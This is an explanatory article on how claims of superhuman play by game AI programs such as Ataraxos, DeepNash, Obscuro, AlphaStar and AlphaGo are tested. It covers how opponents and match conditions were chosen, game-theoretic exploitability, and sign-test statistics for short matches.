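# How Claims of Superhuman Game Play Are Verified

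## What a claim of superhuman play asserts

A program plays a game at a superhuman level when it plays better than the best humans. Researchers have announced such programs for games including chess, Go, poker and Stratego. These announcements have long served as markers of progress in artificial intelligence because games have fixed rules and a winner. The evidence is usually a match against strong players or a series of games on a website where the opponents may not know they are playing a machine. How much it proves depends on who the opponents were, what they knew, how many games they played and how much luck the game involves. But it depends first on what the researchers claimed, because the word "superhuman" is less precise than it seems.

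Two programs for Stratego, a two-player board wargame, illustrate the trouble. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, a piece shows its rank only when it fights, and whoever captures the enemy flag wins. In December 2022 the laboratory DeepMind presented one of the programs, DeepNash. DeepMind (2022) reported "an all-time top-three ranking among human experts" on Gravon, an online games platform, and the scientific paper likewise described DeepNash as competing with human experts. That is a claim of parity with strong players, since a program ranked third still has players above it.

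Three years later, a group from four American universities made the larger claim in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), writing that their program Ataraxos had reached a "vastly superhuman level". Their main evidence was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in which Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Their archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, calls Ataraxos "the first superhuman Stratego AI", which implies that DeepNash was not superhuman. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), a news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

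News coverage in 2022 could have given the impression that DeepNash's superiority to humans at Stratego was already settled. Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’* called the Gravon opponents "top human players", though it gave the researchers' phrase, "human expert level", further down. Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) used the same headline for DeepNash and a program from Meta. Futurism's "almost all human players" was more accurate. The wording also changed in the technical literature. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places DeepNash third among "all professional Gravon Stratego players", although DeepMind had written of experts, and Sokota and colleagues judge that the players it faced there were far below the level of top humans.

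### Four claims under one word

People who call a program superhuman may mean that it beats most players, that it plays as well as experts, that it beats the best humans in ordinary play, or that no opponent of any kind can beat it. "Ordinary play" here means games where strong humans try to win by the methods they would use against one another. Only the claim to beat the best humans fits the definition above, and even that claim is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what conditions.

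A high win rate against a broad field shows little more than that a program beats most players. Most players of almost any game are casual, and experts and world champions both beat them nearly every time, so the win rate doesn't distinguish expert play from champion play. Sokota and colleagues found the same problem with machine opponents. After Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs, they concluded that this benchmark is useful only as a sanity check.

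It is just as uncertain whether a program that plays at expert level can beat the top players. DeepNash, for example, later faced stronger players at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where its makers let attendees play against it. It won 19 games and lost 9, a fine record for an expert, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer.

Some researchers name the best human players and test their program against them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program beat the two strongest human players of this online strategy game by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the game's public ladder, a ranking that pairs players automatically and rates them after each game. The claim is clear about whom the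 program beat, though one may still question how strong the best players of a fairly small game are.

Other writers do not separate superhuman play from optimal play, which is a much stronger property. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) pairs them in a section headed "Superhuman and Optimal Performance". The same section cites the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for the statement that programs have surpassed the highest human level at Go. The statement is true of ordinary play, but AlphaGo's human opponent in that paper was Fan Hui, the European champion, who was by no means the strongest player in the world. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won many international titles, some weeks after the paper was published.

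### What it would mean to be unbeatable

Game theory gives "unbeatable" an exact sense for two-player zero-sum games, those in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Chess, Go, Stratego and two-player poker all belong to this class. A strategy, in the technical sense, is a complete plan: it fixes the probability of every move in every situation that a player could face. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average result when she plays strategy x and her opponent plays strategy y. The opponent's average result is then −u(x, y). A pair of strategies x\* and y\* is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating alone, which means that

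u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every x and y.

The right-hand inequality guarantees that a player using x\* averages at least u(x\*, y\*), the value of the game, against any opponent, even one who knows x\* exactly. In a game that favours neither side, this value is zero, so x\* can lose single games but at least breaks even in the long run.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, none for a draw and minus one for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Suppose that a program always plays rock, and that the best human players choose scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The program would win half its games against them, draw a quarter and lose a quarter. A few thousand games would give overwhelming statistical evidence that it was superior to these players, yet anyone who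 noticed the pattern could beat it every time by playing paper.

Beating the best humans does not prove that a program is unbeatable, and neither do more games against the same people. Those games measure u(x, y) only for the strategies y that the opponents used, while the guarantee covers every y, including strategies no human has thought of. Testing the guarantee requires searching for the best response, which is the strategy that scores highest against the program. The program's exploitability is the amount that the best response wins beyond the value of the game.

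Rock-paper-scissors also shows why a chain of victories can mislead. Always choosing paper beats always choosing rock, which beats always choosing scissors, which beats always choosing paper. When strength is non-transitive in this way, a program can beat a champion who beats everyone else and still lose to one of those other players.

Serious games are less circular, since most differences in skill do line up in an order. A Stratego champion beats a beginner whatever style either adopts. Only experiments can show how much circularity remains among the top players, and one result on Ataraxos suggests that it can be considerable. Before each move, the program runs a search: it guesses at the hidden pieces, plays out continuations with its own neural network moving for both sides, and shifts towards the moves that did well. A penalty keeps the result close to what the network would have played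 without search. With the penalty, search raised the program's rating (a number that predicts the chance of one player beating another) from 2095 to 2218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. They explain that the search had fitted itself to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

A program can get stuck in the same circle during training. Most of the systems discussed here learned at least partly by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts towards whatever wins. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that favours rock will drift to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but none is any better overall, so a rising score against earlier copies is weak evidence of progress. Sokota and colleagues write of "cyclical, divergent,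 or chaotic learning dynamics" in games with hidden information, and they reduce these by making smaller changes as the program grows stronger. DeepNash used a different learning rule to steer towards an approximate equilibrium for the same reason. A method that aims at equilibrium gives reason to expect a robust program, but someone still has to measure how close the finished program came.

Hidden information makes randomness necessary. In a perfect-information game such as chess or Go, both players see the whole position, and a player can make the best move openly every time. In an imperfect-information game such as poker or Stratego, a player who never bluffs or always bluffs reveals what he holds. One researcher quoted by Zewe says that a bluff becomes less valuable as the opponent comes to expect it. The value of a move therefore depends on how often the player makes it and on what he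 would have done with other cards or pieces. A tester can use a stronger program to find the mistakes in a single game of chess, but can seldom do this for a single game of poker, because one game does not show the frequencies that would make a bet right or wrong.

The amount of hidden information also limits what anyone can calculate. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands, few enough for a program to list. Stratego allows more than 10³³ arrangements of the pieces, so no program can check them all to calculate exactly how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium.

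An unbeatable strategy need not be impressive, either. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against any opponent, however weak. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the equilibrium strategy would never use it and would win a point whenever the opponent did. An opponent who chose it in one game out of ten would lose a tenth of a point per game on average. Poker and Stratego have many moves like this, but they are much harder to recognise, so a program close to equilibrium can beat strong humans without studying them.

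The guarantee fails with three or more players. An equilibrium still means that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but it no longer protects the players who keep to it. A single opponent who changes strategy can lower one player's result and raise a third player's, even without gaining anything, and two or more opponents who change together can also lower that player's result. "Unbeatable" therefore has no such exact meaning in six-player poker or in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, and researchers have to rely on results against particular people.

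### How the researchers worded their claims

The titles of the scientific papers mostly claim less than the headlines. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University did use "superhuman" in the titles of their papers on two poker programs, Libratus for two players and Pluribus for six. The title of the paper on DeepStack, which also beat professionals at two-player poker, says "expert-level". The title of DeepMind's paper on AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, claims "Grandmaster level", after the top league on the game's ladder. The title of Meta's paper on Cicero, its Diplomacy program, claims "human-level play".

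| System | Game | Year of paper | Claim in the paper's title | Human opponents | Games against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | 2016 | "Mastering the game of Go" | Fan Hui, European champion | 5 formal games |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2017 | "Expert-level artificial intelligence" | 33 professionals | 44,852 hands |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2018 | "Superhuman AI" | 4 leading specialists | 120,000 hands |
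| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2019 | "Superhuman AI" | Professionals, five at a table | 10,000 hands in the main experiment |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2019 | "Grandmaster level" | Ladder players, anonymous testing | 90 games by the final version |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | 2022 | "Human-level play" | Members of an online league, anonymous testing | 40 games |
| DeepNash | Stratego | 2022 | "Mastering the game of Stratego" | Gravon players, anonymous testing | 50 games |
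| Ataraxos | Stratego | 2025 | "Superhuman AI" | Pim Niemeijer, world champion | 20 games |

"Mastering" is the least helpful of these words because it could describe either an expert or a perfect player. DeepMind used it for both AlphaGo and DeepNash. The three papers with "superhuman" in their titles all report games against top players. Sample sizes such as 20 games of Stratego and 120,000 hands of poker are hard to compare without knowing how much luck each game involves.

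A title also leaves out which version of a program played and under which rules. In Barrage Stratego, a shorter game with fewer pieces, the Ataraxos network without search beat Niemeijer by only 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Zewe writes that the system "outperformed top human players in other strategic games", but Barrage is the only other game for which Sokota and colleagues report human opponents. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three, they compared Ataraxos with earlier programs.

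Once researchers have said what they claim, for which version and under which rules, checking the claim goes in this order:

1. Choose the human opponents, and settle what they know about the program and what they stand to gain.
2. Work out how many games it takes to tell superiority from chance.
3. Correct the results for luck, above all in poker.
4. Where the games took place online, find out who was on the ladder and what the program's rating means.
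5. Where more than two people play, decide what counts as a good result when the others can combine against one player.
6. Search for a strategy that beats the program, even if it has already surpassed every human, as Go programs had.
7. Compare all of this with a standard of evidence for capability claims, in games and outside them.

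## Choosing the human opponents and the conditions of play

A test against the best humans makes a program look stronger than it is if the testers pick people who are not among the best, or if they pick the right people but have them play in conditions that keep them from playing well. Nobody can detect either mistake from the score alone, so a reader needs to know who played, for what reward, how long they had to study the program, whether the program changed in the meantime, and whether both sides had the same clock, controls and view of the game.

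### What the tester decides

The reigning champion is the obvious opponent for testing a superhuman claim. A long match also lets the champion use what they noticed in earlier games, whereas twenty experts who play one game each can do this only if they share their observations. But a champion has one style. Because strength can be non-transitive, a program may do well against that style and badly against a weaker player's, and a field of experts is more likely to include that weaker player. A champion may also be tired or out of practice, whereas one expert's bad day hardly affects the combined result of twenty.

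How human opponents are paid affects how hard they try. An appearance fee gets a champion to take part but, unlike a bonus for each win, gives him no reason to spend his free time looking for the program's weaknesses. A single prize for winning the whole match is riskier for the tester, because a player who has fallen far behind no longer expects to win it and may start to gamble or lose interest.

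Preparation usually favours the program. Strong players routinely study their opponents' past games, but a new program has no published games, while its makers may have the champion's whole career to work from. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its team could study hundreds of his games, but IBM did not give him the machine's recent ones. The team also altered the program between games, which the match rules allowed.

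A program is frozen if its strategy stays the same for the whole match. Freezing favours the human, who can repeat whatever worked. If the program adapts, or its engineers adjust it overnight, a weakness the human finds one day may be gone the next. Libratus, the poker program, changed between sessions in this way. Adapting is fair, since humans do it too, but the match then tests the program together with its computers and sometimes its staff, rather than a single strategy. The result may not apply to any version that people can play against afterwards.

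The clock and the controls matter more in some games than in others. How a chess move is physically made doesn't affect how good it is, but in a real-time video game, a player who can give ten precise orders a second has an advantage that has little to do with judgement.

### Ataraxos against a world champion

The Stratego match between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer is one of the better documented tests of this kind. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives its terms in detail. Niemeijer was almost certainly the right opponent. He has won four world titles and 15 Dutch championships, and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, calls him the best Stratego player ever.

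The two sides played 20 games over three weeks on Strategus, the main website for online competition, with the site's usual clock. The researchers spread the games out so that Niemeijer would not tire and could prepare between them. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game and drew four, which earned him $300 on top of the fee. Winning all 20 would have added $2,000. The pay was modest for three weeks of play by the best player in the world, but the bonus for a win or draw stayed the same whatever the match score.

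Each player had a reserve of 15 minutes, which ran down only after the first three seconds of each move. Ataraxos took about 1.26 seconds a move on one graphics processor, so on average it did not need its reserve. Niemeijer could use all of his, but he lost the chance to think during his opponent's turns, which a slower human opponent would have given him.

Most importantly, Ataraxos did not learn during the match, and Niemeijer knew it, so he could reuse any plan that worked. According to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the archive of the games, three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. His opinion carries some weight because he co-wrote the paper on DeepNash, the earlier program, and so had no obvious reason to flatter a rival. Another leading player, Max Roelofs, says that margins between top players are normally very small because nobody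 can win at Stratego without taking risks. Ataraxos scored 85 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

Twenty games gave Niemeijer little chance to detect subtle patterns in Ataraxos's play. A frozen program can still be unpredictable, since in a game of hidden information its fixed strategy is a set of probabilities. Ataraxos drew a new arrangement of its pieces at random for every game. In about two-thirds of its arrangements, it encloses the flag with bombs, which are immovable pieces that destroy most attackers. Even if Niemeijer had seen where the flag stood after every game, he might easily have counted anything from 9 to 17 enclosed flags in 20, too wide a range to build a plan on. He had a much better chance of noticing something cruder, such as a bluff that always worked. The match is therefore good evidence that Ataraxos had no glaring weakness that a champion could find by hand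 in three weeks, but weak evidence about subtler ones.

His efforts to adapt also complicate the statistics, because a player who experiments, learns and changes his plans does not produce 20 independent trials. Sokota and colleagues note this when they calculate how unlikely the score would be between equally skilled players.

The researchers also tested Ataraxos against a wider range of styles than Niemeijer alone could provide. They took it to the 2025 Stratego World Championship, held from 1 to 3 August, and invited those attending to play. The program won 38 games and lost 2. These were demonstration games against whoever came forward, and the published total does not separate leading contenders from the rest. Ataraxos scored higher than it did against Niemeijer, as one would expect against a weaker field, so the claim that it beats the very best players still depends on the 20-game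 match.

Sokota and colleagues also used several opponents in Barrage Stratego, the shorter variant with eight pieces a side. They chose three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion at the variant, and played 50 games in each series.

| Opponent | Game | Version of Ataraxos | Won–lost–drawn | Score, with a draw as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pim Niemeijer | Stratego | With search | 15–1–4 | 85% |
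| World championship attendees | Stratego | Demonstration games | 38–2–0 | 95% |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | Barrage | Network alone | 36–12–2 | 74% |
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | Barrage | Network alone | 29–17–4 | 62% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Barrage | Network alone | 26–21–3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Barrage | With search | 31–14–5 | 67% |

The same network scored 74 per cent against one champion, Crot, and 55 per cent against another, Niemeijer. Chance may explain part of the gap, since 50 games leave considerable uncertainty. Still, a tester would have reported a crushing victory after playing only Crot and a narrow one after playing only Niemeijer. If a team can test against only one opponent, the choice of opponent can affect the result as much as anything about the program.

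The program's improvement from 55 to 67 per cent between Niemeijer's two Barrage series also does not cleanly measure the value of search. The researchers played the network without search first because another part of the system was still in training. When the full version was ready, they tested it only against Niemeijer, because he had come closest to beating the network. This made the test harder for the program, since he had already played 50 games against a version that arranged its pieces the same way. But a player selected for an unusually good result has probably had some luck, and his next result will tend to be worse even if nothing else changes, which favoured the program.

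Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever software it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The two programs can therefore be compared only through their results against people. Niemeijer beat DeepNash at the 2023 world championship and lost heavily to Ataraxos two years later. Attendees at the two events won 9 of 28 games against DeepNash and 2 of 40 against Ataraxos. The attendees were not the same, but both comparisons favor Ataraxos. A claim of superhuman play can be judged without a match between the programs, because the claim is about humans, and DeepNash's losses to leading players bear on it directly. But because DeepNash no longer runs, the claim about it can never be tested harder than it was at the time, whereas the code for Ataraxos is public.

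### A chess variant with hidden pieces

Fog of War chess differs from ordinary chess in two main ways. Players see only the squares their own pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king, with no warning of check. A program called Obscuro played two sets of games against humans, the second in 2024. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) concluded that it was superhuman. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) again presented it as the first superhuman program for the game, at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

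Obscuro played one set of 117 games against people rated from 1450 to 2006 on chess.com, the website where most people play the variant. The researchers excluded 17 games because of dropped connections, opponents who left early, or opponents who were plainly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. Exclusions after the fact deserve scrutiny, but these make little difference, because Obscuro would still have won 83 per cent of its games if all 17 were counted as losses.

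This result does not establish superhuman play, because the opponents were much weaker than the best human, who had a rating of 2318 at the time of the matches. By the standard formula for turning a rating gap into an expected score, that person would take about 86 per cent of the points against the strongest member of the group and 99 per cent against the weakest. A program that scores 97 per cent against the group may therefore be better than the best human, or about as good. Zhang and Sandholm claim only that these games show Obscuro is stronger than players at the group's level, which is fair.

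The superhuman claim depends on the other set, a 20-game match against the top-ranked player, whom the researchers do not name. Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4. The match took two days, with ten games on each, so the player had one night to analyse the program's play. Niemeijer had three weeks for the same number of games. The researchers also do not say whether the player received any money.

The games were fast, with three minutes per side plus two seconds for every move. When Obscuro played against itself, each side made about 58 moves on average. In a game of that length, a human has roughly five seconds a move to guess where the hidden pieces are. Over those same games, an average of about 17,000 positions were consistent with what the side to move had seen, and Obscuro keeps a complete list of them. No human could do that even with more time, but playing this fast surely makes a human's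 guesses worse.

Zhang and Sandholm had a good reason for their choice of clock. It was the most popular one for the variant on chess.com, and people seldom play the game slowly. The champion was therefore playing under the conditions in which he or she had become champion, and a slow match would have tested a skill that hardly anyone has practised. The claim should still specify that Obscuro beat the best human at fast Fog of War chess. The program's own tests suggest that extra time helps it less and less. With an eighth of a second per move, Obscuro scored 56.4 per cent against a version with half that time. With 16 seconds, it scored only 52.3 per cent against a version with eight. No one has tested whether extra time would help a human more.

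Obscuro ran on a single desktop machine with a six-core processor for its games against humans, so computing power gave it less of an advantage than programs had in many earlier matches.

The game is also very volatile, which affects both what a short match can prove and what a player can learn from it. Most of the 20 games were decided when one side lost a piece because it didn't know where the enemy's pieces were. In one game, Obscuro was behind, sent its queen on a long hunt for the enemy king, left its own king undefended, and won. The opponent could easily have stopped this plan if they had known about it. Zhang and Sandholm see such moves as calculated risks that strong players take well. They are probably right, since a program that was only lucky would rarely win 16 of 20 games against the best player. But a player may not learn much from studying ten such games overnight. Obscuro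 chooses at random among good moves, so it may not repeat on the second day a line that won on the first.

### Equal speed and sight in StarCraft II

Stratego and chess players take turns, so nobody argued much about how Ataraxos or Obscuro moved the pieces. DeepMind faced more argument over how AlphaStar played in January 2019, because both players in StarCraft II act at once. They gather resources, build armies and direct dozens of units on a map much larger than the screen, and professionals give several orders every second.

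DeepMind had AlphaStar play two professionals from the same team in December 2018 and showed the games on 24 January 2019. AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by 5 games to 0 and then Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. The choice of opponents weakens these results as evidence of superhuman play. A StarCraft player controls one of three races, which require very different skills, and AlphaStar had learned only Protoss. TLO specialised in another race and had to play Protoss for the match. MaNa was a strong professional who specialised in Protoss, but he was not the best player in the world.

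The humans also never faced a fixed opponent. DeepMind had trained a population of agents and used a different one in each of the five games against each player. None of the agents adapted during the match, but the effect on the human was much the same as if they had, because whatever TLO noticed in one game might be useless in the next. Niemeijer, by contrast, played a fixed opponent, which was a much more severe test of the program.

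Most of the public argument was about clicking. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and took about a third of a second to react. Critics answered that the average was misleading because professionals make many redundant clicks, partly out of habit and partly to keep their hands warm, whereas nearly all of the program's actions did something. In battles, the program also went above 1,000 actions a minute for short stretches, all of them precise. Oriol Vinyals, a project leader, said on Reddit that the team had capped the program at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods. That allowed 50 actions in five seconds, which the program could still bunch into the moment when a battle was decided. In the most discussed game against MaNa, it surrounded his army with units called Stalkers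 and pulled each one out of danger as it was about to die, on several sides at once.

The other complaint was that AlphaStar did not have to use a camera. A human sees one screenful of the map at a time and must move the camera to see or command anything elsewhere. AlphaStar received information about everything its side could see across the whole map and could act anywhere. Enemy units in the fog stayed hidden from it, but it never had to choose where to look, which is a large part of the game for a human. DeepMind replied that the program shifted its attention between places about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals did, and attributed the wins to better strategic decisions rather than to speed or the interface.

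DeepMind partly tested this on the day of the announcement. MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as he did, and he won. He loaded a few strong units into a flying transport and threatened the program's base with them. Each time AlphaStar turned its main army around to defend, the transport withdrew, then came back. Meanwhile, MaNa built a larger army than AlphaStar's.

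Many viewers concluded that the earlier wins had depended on the wider view, but a single game can't establish that, especially when other conditions had also changed. The new version had trained for only seven days, and MaNa had had five weeks to think about his losses. In games among DeepMind's own agents, the version with the camera had rated almost as high as one without it. That is relevant, but agents trained together share weaknesses, and an opponent from within the group might never have tried the trick with the transport. To settle the question, DeepMind would have needed to train two versions equally, one with the camera and one without, and play each of them many times against the same professionals. In response to the criticism, DeepMind required a camera and tightened the limits on actions for the version it later tested on the public ladder.

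Which advantages a tester should remove is not obvious and depends on the claim being tested. For every move, Ataraxos receives a record of where each piece started, which pieces have threatened or fled from which others, and where and how each captured piece was lost. A human has to remember all this, but hardly anyone calls that unfair, because players have always counted memory as part of skill at board games. StarCraft players count quick hands as part of skill too, and some admire speed above everything else. But DeepMind wanted to show good strategic judgement, and superhuman speed confounded that test. Speed would have mattered less if the claim had been only that the program wins StarCraft games. A team that sets suitable terms before the match avoids having to defend them afterwards.

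### What one champion can stand for

Even under perfect conditions, a match against the best human compares the program with the level humans have reached so far. That level depends on how many people have played the game and how long they have worked at it. In April 2025, chess.com listed 19,150 active players of Fog of War chess, whereas ordinary chess has many millions of players, with coaches, professional careers and centuries of written analysis.

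The number of players alone has a fairly small effect on how good the best one is. If ability followed a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so a hundred times as many players would raise the champion by about one standard deviation. Accumulated study probably matters far more. Fog of War chess became popular only when chess.com offered it, so its best player has had no grandmasters to learn from and few books to read. Stratego is better off, with an annual world championship and players who have competed for decades, but few people have ever made a living from it.

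This does not make the claims false, since Niemeijer and the unnamed chess player were the best humans available and the programs beat them. But "superhuman" implies less in a small game than in chess, where a program must exceed what a large part of humanity's effort has produced. A generation of professionals in the small game might have raised the standard of human play considerably on their own.

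Human opponents also tend to have too little time with the program. Twenty games are enough for a champion to try a few ideas, but people looking for a flaw in a machine usually need to fail many times first, and it helps if they can share what they find. MaNa's trick shows that a human can find such a flaw in the middle of a game, even in a program with an impressive record. A longer trial gives some idea of whether experience would reverse the result. Straka and colleagues report 256 games between their Generals.io program and the player the game's community considers the best of all time. Few people are likely to have had more practice against a program of this kind, and he still lost almost three-quarters of the games.

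## How many games are enough

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, and much of the world concluded that computers had overtaken humans at Go. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have scored 4–1 or better in nearly one match out of five. Ataraxos's record of 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer is much harder to explain by luck, because a player no stronger than Niemeijer would do that well about once in 4,000 such series. Both figures come from the same short calculation, which works for any record of wins and losses.

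### The sign test

The tester starts with a null hypothesis, the explanation they hope to rule out. Here, the null hypothesis is that the players are equally strong, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning any game, and that no game affects another. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that the program would score at least as well as it did if this hypothesis were true. This procedure is a sign test, and it is one-sided because it counts only scores in the program's favour. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, though the threshold is only a convention.

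Five games between equals can turn out in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. AlphaGo wins every game in one of them and loses exactly one game in five of them, so

p = (1 + 5)/32 = 6/32 ≈ 0.19.

For Ataraxos, the usual practice is to leave out the four draws, which favour neither player. The other 16 games can turn out in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. Ataraxos wins all 16 in one of them and loses exactly one in 16 of them, so

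p = (1 + 16)/65,536 = 17/65,536 ≈ 0.00026,

which agrees with the figure that Sokota and colleagues give.

The p-value of 0.19 is not the chance that Lee was AlphaGo's equal, which also depends on what one believed before the match. Someone who initially thought every win rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would be 89 per cent sure after the match that AlphaGo was the stronger player. The score was evidence that AlphaGo was stronger, but not enough to convince a sceptic.

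### How much stronger?

A p-value also does not show how large the program's advantage is. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that are consistent with the score. Its lower end is the win rate at which the program would score this well or better only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would score this badly or worse equally rarely. Intervals calculated this way contain the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time.

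AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 28 to 99.5 per cent for its win rate against him. The result is therefore consistent with Lee being the clear favourite, and also with AlphaGo beating him almost every time. Excluding draws, Ataraxos's interval is 70 to 99.8 per cent.

Only the lower end of the confidence interval matters for a claim of superiority, so some researchers put the whole 5 per cent chance of error at that end and report a single lower bound. Straka and colleagues do this for their Generals.io program. The table gives the same kind of bound for the other matches.

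| Program and opponent | Won–lost, draws left out | p-value | 95% lower bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui (formal games) | 5–0 | 0.031 | 55% |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui (all games) | 8–2 | 0.055 | 49% |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 0.19 | 34% |
| AlphaGo, Ke Jie | 3–0 | 0.125 | 37% |
| Ataraxos, Pim Niemeijer | 15–1 | 0.00026 | 74% |
| Obscuro, top Fog of War player | 16–4 | 0.006 | 60% |
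| Generals.io program, "shimatetsu" | 32–18 | 0.032 | 51% |
| Generals.io program, "Mithraaaa" | 189–67 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 68% |

### Planning a match that can succeed

A tester who wants a clear answer has to consider the number of games before play begins. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the program really is better, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent.

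Suppose that a program's true win rate against a champion is 75 per cent and that they play 23 games. Sixteen wins are then enough for significance, since an equal player would win that many only 4.7 per cent of the time. The program will win 16 or more about 80 per cent of the time. For other true win rates p, a good approximation to the number of games needed is

n ≈ ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

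The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances above the mean, in standard deviations, at which the top 5 per cent and the top 20 per cent of a bell curve begin. The denominator has the largest effect, because halving the program's edge over 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of games needed.

| True win rate | Games needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 |
| 75% | 23 |
| 60% | about 150 |
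| 55% | about 620 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

Confirming that a machine wins 55 per cent of its Go games against a champion would take 620 serious games, and no champion will play that many. In practice, a short match can confirm only a large superiority. If a fifth of the games end in draws, as in the Ataraxos series, the tester needs to schedule a quarter more games.

Five games are too few for almost any purpose. In AlphaGo's five-game match in Seoul, only a 5–0 score would have been statistically significant, and a program with a true win rate of 75 per cent wins all five games less than a quarter of the time. AlphaGo would have needed a true win rate of about 96 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The later three-game match against Ke Jie could not have produced a significant result, because even a 3–0 score has a p-value of one in eight. Both matches were public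 events planned around a champion's availability, and they should not be read as failed experiments.

### Why people believed AlphaGo anyway

In March 2016, Simon Lucas told a computer Go mailing list that a colleague from outside the field had raised this problem with him, saying that in another week Lee might have won 4–1. Lucas accepted the arithmetic but still believed, like most people, that AlphaGo was the better player. He argued that a game of Go is unlike a coin toss because its result comes from hundreds of separate decisions, which observers can also judge.

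Professionals judged the play live, in games of 176 to 280 moves. Lee said after the second game that he had never felt ahead. He had predicted before the match that he would win by a landslide, so his change of mind carries some weight. But people cannot reliably judge play that is better than their own. Midway through the second game, AlphaGo's estimate already pointed to a win, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. In the fifth game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), commentators kept changing their minds about who was leading, and an early AlphaGo move looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. Expert opinion was good evidence that AlphaGo played at the level of a top professional, but weaker evidence on which of two such players was stronger.

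DeepMind had already tested AlphaGo in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to nine. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that the two played ten games over five days. AlphaGo won the five formal games, which allowed an hour a side plus overtime, by 5–0. It won the five informal games, which allowed only the 30-second overtime periods, by 3–2.

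In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo chose the move most likely to win, however narrowly, so its margins don't reliably show how close a game was.

The formal games total 12 wins and 1 loss (p = 0.0017). Without the games against Fan Hui, who was far from the top of the world ranking, the total is 7 wins and 1 loss (p = 0.035). But these totals combine three different programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports ratings from an internal tournament of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui, 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, and 4,858 for Master, which Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit with the win over Ke Jie. By the standard rating formula, Master would score over 99 per cent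 against the version that beat Lee, so its win over Ke Jie adds very little evidence that the earlier version was superhuman.

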